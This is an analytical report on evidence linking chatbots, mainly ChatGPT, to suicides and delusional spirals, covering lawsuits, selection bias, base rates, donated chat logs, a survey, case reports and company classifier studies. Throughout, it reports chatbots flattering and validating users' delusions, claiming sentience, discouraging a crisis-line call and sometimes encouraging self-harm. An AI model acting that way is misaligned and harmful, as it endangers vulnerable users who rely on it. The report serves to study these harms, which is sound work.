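| Mathias Habib | 15 | ChatGPT | Suicide | None, according to his family | Nearly three years of light use, then three months of philosophy |
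| Adam Raine | 16 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Suicide | – | Months of conversations |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Suicide | – | Four-hour conversation before his death |
| Bowen Wan | 31 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Epilepsy death | Epilepsy since age 14 | 10,761 messages in one month |
| Austin Gordon | 40 | ChatGPT | Suicide | Mental health struggles | Intimate conversations |
| Alice Carrier | Adult | ChatGPT (older version) | Suicide | Suicidal thoughts from 2024 | From 2023 |
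| Six others in the November 2025 suits | 17 to 48 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Three suicides, three survivors | – | – |

GPT-4o is the most obvious common factor, since all eight cases in the 2025 petition involve it. That is weak evidence against GPT-4o in particular, because it was ChatGPT's main model when most of the harm allegedly occurred. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, so Habib's conversations in late March and April were presumably with a different model. If his family's account is right, retiring GPT-4o did not remove the danger.

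Several of these people also started by using a general-purpose chatbot, not a companion app, for ordinary tasks, and ended up confiding in it. Carrier wanted help with technical problems, Habib wanted help with homework, and Gordon's mother says he first used ChatGPT as a resource.

The people in these cases range in age from 14 to 48, and their intensity of use varies even more. According to RadarOnline, Wan exchanged 10,761 messages with ChatGPT in September 2025, or about 2,500 a week. That is roughly a hundred times the average for ChatGPT users in mid-2025, or fifty times if the total includes ChatGPT's replies. Habib, by contrast, had no pattern of excessive use, according to his family.

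Even so, "light use" may be a poor description of Habib's last months. His father speaks of "a few conversations" over three months, but the family also says that investigators named prolonged exposure to personalised philosophical discussions as a contributing factor. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" had come up 32 times in three sessions. A boy who spends few hours with a chatbot can still have very intense conversations with it, yet a ranking of users by yearly messages would place him near the bottom.

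Claims that a user had no prior illness also deserve some caution. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, describes Habib as a healthy boy with no history of mental health issues and says that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. But an illness can go unrecognized, especially at 15. Lawyers also have reasons to stress either health or illness. A healthy history makes the chatbot look like the only cause, while an illness that the user had disclosed to the chatbot, as Gordon's mother alleges he did, makes the danger look foreseeable. The medical histories in complaints are therefore partly arguments, and a tally of them would reflect legal strategy as much as the users' actual mental health.

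Even if the account of Habib's case is accurate, it does not fit a simple picture of visible vulnerability. He was a minor, which his family says ChatGPT could tell, but nothing else marked him as vulnerable before January 2026. He was in crisis by 30 March. His age and his question that night would both have given a system reason to act, but a system that looked only for heavy use or a known psychiatric condition would have had nothing to act on.

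### How a case enters the record

A harm becomes a well-known case only after passing several filters. The table gives each filter's likely effect on the shares of minors, heavy users and ChatGPT among these cases. These effects are inferences from how the suits came about, since nobody has compared the recorded cases with the unrecorded ones.

| What a case usually needs | Minors | Heavy users | ChatGPT |
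|---|---|---|---|
| A severe outcome | Lowers | Unclear | Unclear |
| Surviving chat logs | Raises | Raises | Unclear |
| Relatives who look | Raises | Raises | Unclear |
| A law firm with a strategy | Raises | Raises | Raises |
| A large product | Unclear | Unclear | Raises |
| An American court | Unclear | Unclear | Raises |
| Press interest | Raises | Raises | Raises |

Minors are probably over-represented in lawsuits and press reports. Selecting for severe outcomes lowers their share, since suicide is rarer among children than among adults, but most of the other filters raise it. Parents usually live with their children, can access their devices and have a legal claim if they die. An adult who lives alone may have nobody who thinks to check their chat history. RadarOnline's list includes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29 after confiding for months in a ChatGPT persona, reportedly without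 the knowledge of her parents or therapist. Lawyers' specialties also affect which cases are filed. The Social Media Victims Law Center was founded in 2021 in response to social media's harm to young people, so it was best placed to find clients among parents of teenagers.

A rough calculation shows how strong this selection would have to be. Two of the five people whose deaths are described in the 2025 petition were minors. Suppose that minors are a tenth of ChatGPT's users and die by suicide at a third of the adult rate. If the chatbot had no effect, about one in 28 suicides among users would then be a minor's. For selection alone to turn one in 28 into two in five, a minor's death would have to be 18 times as likely as an adult's to lead to a suit. That is a large difference, though perhaps not impossible given who brings these suits. Five deaths and two invented assumptions are not enough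 to distinguish such strong selection from a real excess of risk.

Heavy users are probably over-represented as well, because long transcripts give lawyers more evidence and relatives are more likely to suspect a chatbot that someone used all night. The plaintiffs argue in their petition that memory, human-like manners, sycophancy and constant availability were designed to foster dependency. That theory also fits someone who talked to ChatGPT for months better than someone who received one terrible answer in a five-minute exchange, even if both were harmed equally.

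ChatGPT's share of the cases is high partly because so many people use it. The petition cites a March 2025 report that about 72% of chatbot users had used ChatGPT. Suits against one company are also easier to combine, which gave the lawyers a reason to put similar cases forward first. They based their request for coordination on all eight cases involving the same defendants, product and version. When the November suits were filed, the two firms behind them had six cases pending against Character.AI and seven over ChatGPT. Character.AI has far fewer users, so its rate of suits per user must have been much higher. That might reflect a more dangerous product or a younger audience, or simply that the same firms had been investigating Character.AI since 2024.

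Location also affects which cases reach court. According to the petition, 67.7 million of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in August 2025 were in the United States, a little under 10%. A foreign family has to find an American lawyer before it can join the California proceeding. Charbel Habib said that he went three months without information while Lebanese police examined his son's devices, and only later connected with Tech Justice Law. His case is the first in the proceeding from the Middle East, according to Focal News. If ChatGPT contributes to deaths at all, his son's is unlikely to have been the first there.

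The filters also introduce a delay. The Raines sued four and a half months after their son's death, and the Habibs after almost six. Carrier's mother sued in the year after her daughter died. In November 2025, the petition's lawyers were already investigating the cases of dozens of other potential claimants. Many of the 2026 suits therefore concern conversations from 2025, so the rise from 12 to 33 does not mean that ChatGPT became more dangerous during 2026.

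### The comparison with reports of drug side effects

Drug regulators have long dealt with cases that reach them this way. Doctors, patients and manufacturers can report a suspected side effect without proving that the drug caused it. Regulators search the reports for signals, which are drug-symptom pairs that appear more often than expected, and then look for studies that can test them. The reports alone cannot give a rate, because nobody knows what fraction of affected patients reported, and the reports do not include people who took the drug and had no side effects.

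Publicity can greatly increase the number of reports. In 2007 a thyroid tablet used in New Zealand changed formulation but kept the same active ingredient. The country had received fewer than twenty reports of side effects from the tablet over the previous three decades, but it received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change. Researchers at the University of Auckland found that reporting rose after television coverage, particularly for the symptoms that the broadcasts had mentioned. Some patients may well have reacted to the new tablets, but no one could tell from the reports how many did.

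Chatbot lawsuits could follow a similar course. The Raine suit of August 2025 received wide coverage, and other families who read about it had a reason to look through a relative's chats. Some would have found real failures they would otherwise have missed, so new cases after publicity need not be false alarms. But the date of a suit reflects when people started looking more than when the harm occurred.

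Lawsuits differ from drug side-effect reports in two ways. Regulators accept reports from anyone, whereas lawyers select clients with a good chance of winning, so lawsuits are a narrower sample. But a drug report rarely contains more than a name, a dose and a symptom, while a chat log can record what the user wrote and how the chatbot replied. Clinicians' case reports and donated chat logs are also selected, but in different ways from court cases.

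### Why the number of cases gives no rate

Many ChatGPT users would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The World Health Organization estimated that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly nine in every 100,000. At that rate, about 108,000 of 1.2 billion users would die by suicide each year, or about 300 a day. ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population, and their rate may well be lower, but even half the world rate would mean 54,000 suicides a year.

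If only one in a hundred of those people talked to ChatGPT about suicide, more than 1,000 families a year could find such a conversation in a relative's chat history, even if ChatGPT contributed to none of the deaths. The 33 coordinated suits, some of them by survivors, are few by comparison. So a few dozen deaths soon after such conversations don't show that the conversations contributed to any of them, or that ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide.

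By the same arithmetic, a small number of lawsuits does not show that chatbots cause few deaths. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, it would cause about 1,080 deaths a year, and most might never lead to a lawsuit. Thirty suits could mean that a chatbot contributed to 30 deaths and every family sued, or that it contributed to 3,000 and one family in a hundred did. ChatGPT could also prevent deaths on balance, for example by listening to someone late at night or persuading them to call a friend. Lawsuits cannot show that benefit, because nobody sues over a death that did not happen.

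The base rate does not show what happened in a particular case, however. The plaintiffs claim that the chatbot gave specific replies to a user in danger who later died, and a transcript can confirm or refute that claim without data on the total number of users. Whether the replies changed the outcome is a separate question, and they may not have, because some people who use chatbots would die by suicide anyway.

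### What a single case can establish

One authentic transcript is enough to show that a failure is possible. If ChatGPT discouraged Carrier from calling a crisis line, its safeguards did not reliably prevent such responses, however rare they are on average. OpenAI did not dispute the exchanges in its reply to her mother's suit, but said it had since strengthened ChatGPT's responses in such situations.

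Cases can also show how a failure unfolds, which an overall percentage cannot. Carrier's mother describes a chatbot that first gave the right answer and later stopped. She blames updates that made ChatGPT sound more human. But OpenAI has admitted that safeguards weaken in long conversations, so the length of the exchanges may have caused the change while the model stayed the same. Researchers could test both explanations by giving old and new versions the same long conversation, but without this case they might not have known to look for a reversal.

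Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over evidence. The lawyers in the California proceeding expect to collect terabytes of electronic records, question at least 20 company employees, and fight over which experts may testify about causation. A verdict would decide whether a company was liable for one person's death or injury, but it would not show how many other people were harmed. The internal records might be more useful for that if they include counts of flagged accounts and of what happened afterwards, though much of what companies disclose in lawsuits never becomes public.

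If the Habib family's account is accurate, at least one user died after a harmful exchange without being a heavy user or having a known illness. The case would then show that a company can't protect everyone by monitoring only heavy users and people with a diagnosis, though most of the harm could still fall on a small group.

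## Case reports, chat logs and psychiatric records

Most of the best-known lawsuits concern suicide. Doctors, researchers and a support group have gathered other cases, most of which concern delusions. Some are doctors' reports on single patients, published in medical journals. Others come from chat logs that users gave to researchers, a survey of people who blame a chatbot for harm, and searches of hospital records. These sources reveal more than a legal complaint does about how the harm develops, but only the hospital records include the total number of patients among whom the cases were found.

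### A theory of delusional spirals

A delusional spiral is a run of conversations in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), most cases begin with harmless everyday use and gradually drift away from it. At some point the user offers an unusual idea, perhaps as a question. The chatbot agrees and adds details, which give the user more to believe and ask about. The user comes back with a stronger version, and the chatbot builds on that as well. As the conversations grow longer, the user sleeps less and sees fewer people, so fewer people have a chance to object. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that a minority of users drift this way, over days or weeks.

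The first false idea can also come from the chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who got a wrong explanation from a chatbot while discussing physics and came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. The user decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot responded with flattery.

Psychiatric researchers Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, trace the process to chatbots mirroring the user's language, personalising what they write, and validating ideas without checking them against reality. A user who gets his own idea back in his own vocabulary, with details from his own life, could easily mistake it for a second opinion. The researchers present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions by design?*,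 add that chatbots may validate persecutory beliefs (that others mean the person harm) as well as grandiose ones (that the person has special powers or a special mission). Persecutory beliefs could speed up the loss of outside contact, because someone who thinks his family is plotting against him has a reason to stop talking to them.

Sceptics reply that delusions have always drawn on the technology of the day. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper about patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* makes this argument about chatbots but concedes that chatbots, unlike books and films, can converse. The dispute is therefore about whether a chatbot's replies change the course of a delusion or only supply its content.

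### Nineteen users' chat logs

Moore and colleagues obtained chatbot logs from 19 users, one of whom died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some users had answered a call for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences.

The researchers wrote 28 codes, each defining something a message might contain, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A Google Gemini model then checked every message against the codes for its type of sender (user or chatbot), with the three preceding messages as context. On average, it labelled 15.5% of each of the 19 users' messages as delusional. The rate for all their messages pooled together was nearly the same, at 15.3%, so the people who wrote the most do not seem to have written delusional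 messages at a higher rate than the others.

The two largest chat logs in the paper contain 48% of all the messages, and the five smallest together contain less than 1%, so most of the pooled results depend heavily on two people. The largest log has 121,415 messages over 583 days. If the user wrote about half of them, that is roughly 100 a day, compared with three or four for the average ChatGPT user.

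To check the model's labels, human coders judged 560 messages. The model's agreement with the majority of coders had a Cohen's kappa of 0.566, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The coders reached 0.613 among themselves on a similar measure, so the model did nearly as well as could be expected on such an ambiguous task. But its errors were mostly from applying codes too often. Among 280 randomly chosen messages, the model applied a code 49 times and the human majority only 25 times, so the paper's percentages are probably too high for at least some codes. Of the 12 user messages in the check that the model labelled delusional, the human majority confirmed eight.

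Moore and colleagues found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, although one chart caption gives more than 70%. Either figure overstates how sycophantic the chatbots were, because the markers include encouragement (65% of chatbot messages) and restating what the user had said (about 36%), which are both normal in a helpful conversation. Attributing grand or historic significance to the user or the user's ideas is more worrying. The model labeled 37.5% of chatbot messages this way, but the human coders barely agreed with one another on which messages fit that label (a kappa of 0.167).

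Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages at the same relative point. They continued more than 50% longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient. Affection may keep people talking, or long conversations may lead to affection. The calculation also didn't adjust for how long each user's conversations usually were, so a few people who were both talkative and romantically attached could account for much of the pattern.

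Suicidal messages came from an even smaller group. The researchers confirmed 69 of them by hand, and only three of the 19 users had sent five or more. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed users to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. That 9.9% is about seven replies, too few for a reliable failure rate but enough to confirm that evidence of such failures isn't limited to plaintiffs' claims.

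The biggest limitation is that the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusions and had no comparison group. The logs therefore can't show whether chatbots flatter these users more than they flatter people with everyday requests, or how many users receive the same flattery without being harmed.

### Whether the chatbot influences the user

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same 19 users to ask who was influencing whom. They started from the labels that marked each message as delusional or not, and fitted a model that predicts the next label from the earlier ones. In the model, every delusional message leaves an influence that fades with each turn:

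influence after n turns = strength × e^(−λn)

The influences of successive messages add up if new ones arrive before the old ones have faded. Their sum raises the log-odds that the next message will be delusional (the odds are the probability that it will be, divided by the probability that it won't). An influence loses half its strength in ln 2 ÷ λ turns, which is its half-life. The last column of the table converts the average influence into a multiplier of the odds.

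| Influence | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average influence on log-odds | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 | 3.0 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect was almost gone after two turns. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker but lasted longer. On average, the chatbot's influence on itself was by far the largest. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. The uncertainty ranges for the other three averages overlap, so their ranking is unreliable.

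A simple technical explanation for the chatbot's consistency is that a language model writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If that is the cause, starting a new conversation should break the spiral. But some of the users Moore and colleagues describe worked against this reset. One pasted the same ritual message into conversation after conversation to bring back the chatbot's personality. Memory that carries over between conversations might have the same effect without any effort by the user.

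Mehta and colleagues then removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, so that the chatbot only echoed the user. This version fitted the logs much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). But with 390,000 messages, even a slight influence would be statistically significant, so the size of the effect matters more. A rise of about 50% in the odds is moderate.

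The test also can't show that the chatbot caused the user's delusions, only that its earlier messages help to predict the user's later ones. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could explain this. For example, a manic episode that worsens overnight could fill hours of conversation with delusional messages from both sides. The labelling might also add to the pattern, because the labelling model was given the three preceding messages, and an extravagant chatbot reply could affect how it labelled the user's answer. An experiment that tried to induce delusions would be unethical, so stronger evidence will have to come from other methods.

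The analysis covers only replies that endorsed delusions, so it doesn't show that a more sceptical chatbot would have helped. Mehta and colleagues cite clinical work suggesting that flatly contradicting a delusion is often ineffective.

### 185 reports from a support group

The largest collection of cases comes from a survey on the Human Line Project's website, which ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 responses, of which 95 were about the respondent and 90 about someone else, usually a relative or partner. Pairs of clinicians coded every response and found delusions in 102 (55.1%). In 50 of those (49.0%), the respondent described the chatbot validating the beliefs. According to the reports, 39 of the 185 people had been admitted to hospital, 31 had lost a job and four had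 died by suicide.

Nobody verified these accounts, and people who had benefited from chatbots had little reason to respond. Morrin and colleagues treat the survey as an early warning, as regulators treat reports of drug side effects, rather than as a measure of how common the harm is. The answers also depended heavily on who wrote them.

| Share of reports mentioning | About themselves (95) | About someone else (90) | All (185) |
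|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% | 55.1% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | 40.5% |
| Social isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | 56.8% |
| Validation by the chatbot | 37.9% | 25.6% | 31.9% |
| Intensive use | 14.7% | 31.1% | 22.7% |
| Age under 18 | 12.6% | 1.1% | 7.0% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% (form did not ask) | 32.4% |
| Suspected first mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% | 44.9% |

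People who have lost insight do not recognise that their beliefs may be symptoms, so they are unlikely to fill in a form about chatbot harm. The survey's reports of the most severe delusions therefore probably come from relatives. Relatives may never have read the conversations, which would explain why fewer of them mentioned validation. Some of the gap between relatives' reports and users' own may also come from the questions, since the form for relatives asked directly whether the person had become isolated.

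The survey does not confirm the chat logs fully independently, because both sets of researchers found people through the Human Line Project, whose chief executive co-wrote the survey paper. Moore and colleagues also thank Allan Brooks, a plaintiff in the November 2025 lawsuits, for connecting them with participants, some of whom had already appeared in the press. The same person could be in a lawsuit, a newspaper story, the logs and the survey, so the totals should not be added together.

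### Heavy users, minors and people already ill

The survey most strongly supports the claim about heavy users. Morrin and colleagues counted use as intensive if it took up most waking hours, or if the person repeatedly had sessions that lasted at least eight hours or went on overnight. Very few people can be using chatbots that much, since the 981 participants in the extended-use experiment averaged about five minutes a day. If as many as 1% of all users did, intensive users' share of the survey, 22.7%, would be about 23 times their share of all users. Their true share of the survey could be higher, because accounts that left out the hours were not counted as intensive.

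Staying up all night with a chatbot can be a symptom of mania, so the over-representation of heavy users does not show that long hours made anyone ill. As with the lawsuits, relatives may also be more likely to report heavy users.

The evidence on minors is much weaker. Only 13 of the 185 reports concerned someone under 18. That 7% would suggest concentration only if it exceeded minors' share of all chatbot users, and it is below even the one-tenth assumed earlier for ChatGPT. Two of the five people whose deaths the 2025 court petition describes were minors. The difference fits the suspicion that lawsuits over-represent minors, but the survey may just as well under-represent them. Only one of the 90 reports about someone else concerned a minor, which is surprising if many parents knew about the survey. Minors may also be at more risk of suicidality than of delusions, and most of these cases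 are about delusions. The chat logs provide no evidence on minors, because only four of the 19 users gave demographic details, and all four were aged between 30 and 55.

Whether harm falls on people who were already ill depends on what counts as ill. The overall figure of 32.4% with an earlier diagnosis is misleadingly low because the form for relatives did not ask about diagnoses. Among people writing about themselves, the figure was 54.7%. The chat logs seem consistent with this. By the model's labels, 15 of the 19 users sent at least five messages in which they said they had, or believed they had, a mental disorder. But these included self-diagnoses, which some users may have arrived at during the spiral.

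Far fewer people had a history of psychosis. Only 8.4% of those writing about themselves reported a psychotic disorder diagnosis, so a safeguard limited to people with that diagnosis would have missed more than nine in ten of this group. Clinicians suspected a first mental illness in 44.9% of all reports, but they often disagreed about this (kappa = 0.35), and a worried relative's brief account is a poor basis for ruling out earlier problems. Still, the survey casts doubt on the idea that these harms fall mainly on people whom a psychiatrist would already have identified as prone to psychosis. It fits the broader claim that many of those affected had some earlier psychological difficulty, but a large part of the population has had such difficulty. Nobody can calculate how much an earlier diagnosis raises the risk without the same information from users who came to no harm.

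### Clinical case reports

Doctors who publish a case report have examined the patient, so they are better placed than lawyers or survey researchers to look for causes other than the chatbot, and they usually find some.

In 2025, Joseph Pierre and three colleagues published *"You're Not Crazy"*, an early case report of new-onset psychosis in a chatbot user. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes what appears to be the same patient, a restless healthcare professional taking medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). After two nights of using a chatbot, she became convinced that her dead brother was communicating with her through digital traces. Her grief, restlessness and medication might each have contributed. This was her first psychosis, but she could still have been unusually vulnerable that week.

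*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a slower case in a 13-year-old girl in London, whose parents took her to an emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia and confusion. She had grandiose delusions and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. After confiscating her phone, her parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies to her questions about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. The order of events and the supernatural theme shared by the chats and the delusions are consistent with the chatbot having contributed. But she also had a fever and had not slept for a week, and doctors investigated physical causes extensively.

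In another case, psychosis came before heavy chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a history of social anxiety who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. Six weeks later he had improved little, and he had gone from spending a few hours on games and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. This heavy use can't have started the psychosis, though it may have made recovery harder.

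*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reaches a similar judgement about a patient whose mania followed drug use. The clinicians did not consider the chatbot the primary cause but thought it had affected the patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment. Case reports like these suggest that chatbots amplify illness rather than cause it on their own, at least among people who end up in psychiatric care. They can't show how often this happens, because doctors write up the cases they find striking.

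### Psychiatric records

With hospital records, researchers can count cases among a known number of patients. In Denmark, Sidse Godske Olsen and two colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the notes suggested harm from chatbots in 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem, in 11 patients, followed by suicidality or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five.

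The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, or about one in 1,400. OpenAI also estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, but the match is a coincidence, since the Danish researchers counted suspected harm among psychiatric patients from September 2022 to June 2025.

The Danish figure also doesn't measure the rate of harm among chatbot users, because the denominator includes patients who never used one. The search terms appeared in the notes of only 126 patients, and many more must have used a chatbot without a clinician writing it down. If a fifth of the patients had used a chatbot, the 38 cases would amount to about one in 280 users. Unrecorded cases would raise that rate, and Professor Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls the 38 the tip of the iceberg. But clinicians may also have been more likely to mention a chatbot when it worried them. The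 notes of 32 patients, nearly as many, described apparently constructive uses, such as company or help in understanding symptoms.

A newer study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, reports a lower rate, based on notes from December 2022 to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. It found 28 cases of chatbot use that seemed to worsen psychosis among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, or about one in 7,700. Most of the difference from the Danish rate comes from what each team counted. The Danish total includes eating disorders, anxiety and other problems, and the Danish delusion cases alone come to about one in 4,900.

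The Vanderbilt study included only patients with a documented psychotic disorder, so it excludes anyone whom a chatbot pushed into an eating disorder or a suicidal crisis without psychosis, and anyone whose delusions were never diagnosed. Neither study can test whether people with mental illness are at higher risk than others, because both searched only psychiatric patients' records. Testing that would require the same search in records from family doctors or emergency departments, along with information about who used a chatbot.

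### Why so many cases began in mid-2025

Of the 185 survey reports, 86 gave a date for the start of the harm, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o and gave ChatGPT memory across conversations. If either change caused the cluster, one company's design decision would have harmed many people who might otherwise have been fine.

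The update explains little of a six-month cluster, because OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. It could have started some spirals that continued afterwards, but not those that began in August. GPT-4o without the update is a more plausible cause, since 81% of the messages with an identifiable model in the donated logs came from GPT-4o. But it was also the main model at the time, and Moore and colleagues found that its successor, GPT-5, still showed sycophancy and delusional content.

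The memory feature fits the dates better because it remained in place. There is also some independent evidence that stored personal information makes chatbots more agreeable. However, the form for relatives had no question about whether memory was switched on, so the survey can't link memory to particular cases.

Growth in use could have produced much of the rise in cases without any change in the product's behaviour. ChatGPT users sent nearly six times as many messages a day in June 2025 as in June 2024. If the risk per message had stayed constant, about six times as many cases would have begun in June 2025 as a year earlier. Growth probably also explains why about 86% of the chatbot interactions in the Vanderbilt cases date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Growth doesn't explain why reported cases became rarer after September 2025, since the number of users kept rising.

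The survey's timing probably explains that. The survey closed on 2 February 2026, and the median duration of symptoms in the reports was four months. Many people whose delusions began in December would still have been ill, and their families might not yet have connected the illness with a chatbot. People who fell ill in 2023 or 2024 had less reason to look for a support group by the time this one opened its survey in August 2025. The dates are also rough, because the form for relatives asked only when "this" had happened, which could mean the first strange remark or the hospital admission.

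Growth in use and the survey's dates could therefore produce a peak in mid-2025 by themselves, so the peak is only weak evidence that GPT-4o or memory was responsible. The evidence would be stronger if cases peaked after April 2025 among ChatGPT users but not among users of other chatbots. The survey is too small for that comparison, with only 15 reports about Character.AI. OpenAI could better test the role of GPT-4o and memory with its own data by comparing the same accounts before and after they received memory, and by checking whether signs of psychosis or mania rose while the sycophantic update was live.

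## Company analyses of how risky conversations are distributed

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have analysed their companies' chat logs, which outside researchers don't have in full. OpenAI's researchers counted each user's emotional conversations, but only among people who used ChatGPT's voice mode unusually heavily in late 2024. Anthropic's researchers searched a random sample of Claude conversations for content much closer to harm, but they couldn't tell which conversations came from the same person. Neither analysis shows what share of users accounts for most of the risk.

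### Labels and summaries in place of readers

Both companies used classifiers to avoid having staff read people's chats. In these studies, a classifier is a language model that follows written instructions to label each conversation, and the researchers work with the labels. One OpenAI classifier judged whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name, such as "honey", and answered yes, no or unsure.

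Sharma and colleagues used a tool called Clio, which also describes what the labelled conversations have in common. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales and wrote a short description of the behaviour behind the more serious grades. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The researchers saw percentages and group summaries but no individual's chat. One group, for example, consisted of users whose suspicions about surveillance Claude kept confirming.

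This protects users' privacy but makes errors harder to find. To check the grades, one person graded 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same grade in 74% of the 350 comparisons and came within one grade in 96%. Agreement was decent, but rare labels need a much stricter test. About 110,000 of the 1.5 million conversations passed the first screen, and roughly 1,140 were graded severe for potential to distort the user's view of reality. If Opus had wrongly given that grade to only 1% of the conversations that passed, about 1,100 of the severe grades would be false alarms. Fifty test conversations are too few to rule out such an error rate.

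The first screen errs in the other direction. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that the full grading would have marked as moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise, and the rates are probably reliable only to an order of magnitude at best.

### ChatGPT's heaviest voice users

Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They used five broad labels, such as loneliness and dependence, and twenty narrower ones, such as a user seeking emotional support or a chatbot claiming to be sentient.

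The researchers expected emotional use to be more common among heavy users, so each day they listed the 1,000 users who had sent the most messages in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Anyone who appeared on the list once stayed in the study. These "power users" triggered every label more often than randomly chosen voice users did, and some labels more than twice as often.

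Phang and colleagues analyzed about 6,000 power users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. For each label, they ranked these users by the share of their voice conversations that triggered it. For most labels, most users triggered the label in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. Among the tenth of users who triggered them most, the labels appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

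That last tenth is about 600 people from an already extreme group, at a time when ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users, so the finding does not mean that a tenth of ChatGPT's users regularly had emotional conversations. Voice users also differ from other users. In a separate sample of about 400,000 conversations from October and November 2024, most labels appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. Much of this gap is probably due to differences in who chooses voice, because voice users did not clearly show more emotion in the accompanying 28-day trial, where researchers assigned people to use voice or text.

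The "power users" were also a mixed group, since one day of heavy use was enough to qualify. Only about half of them used ChatGPT on 14 or more days during the study. Someone with four voice conversations, two of them emotional, would rank as high as someone with 200, 100 of them emotional, although the second person is much more likely to have a lasting attachment.

Phang and colleagues also ranked users separately for each label, so the 10% of users who most often expressed loneliness may not be the same 10% whom the chatbot most often called by a pet name. The rankings don't identify a single group of highly emotional users, though some overlap seems likely.

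The researchers conclude that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of emotional use. The rankings support this, but they show how often each user's conversations triggered a label, not each user's share of all labelled conversations. For example, if the top tenth triggered a label in 25% of their conversations, everyone else did so in 1%, and all users held the same number of conversations, the top tenth would account for about 74% of the labelled ones. Their share would be smaller if they held fewer, longer conversations.

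Long conversations can also distort comparisons between heavy and light users. If one flagged message is enough to flag a whole conversation, a long conversation has more chances of a false alarm. The platform analysis was less exposed to this because the model judged each conversation as a whole, but the analysis of the trial's conversations went message by message. There the researchers tried an adjusted score for any conversation with at least K messages:

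adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) ÷ C(N, K)

N is the number of messages, m is the number flagged, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score is the chance that K messages picked at random would include at least one flagged message. With K set at 10, a 100-message conversation with one flagged message scores 0.1 instead of 1. The adjustment lowered the heaviest users' scores relative to everyone else's, but the overall pattern stayed similar.

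### Three months of tracking

Phang and colleagues then followed the power users over three months. For each user and label, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered the label. Among users with at least 14 days of use, most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group of users became more emotional over time.

The result seems to count against the dose explanation, in which risk grows with use. If months of conversation usually deepened attachment, more of the lines should have risen. But tracking began only after a user had reached the daily top 1,000, so an attachment formed earlier would appear as a flat line. Some of the downward slopes could also reflect the tendency of an exceptional day to be followed by more ordinary ones. For the few users whose emotional use grew, the researchers could not tell whether the cause was the chatbot's behaviour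 or something in the person's life, such as a divorce.

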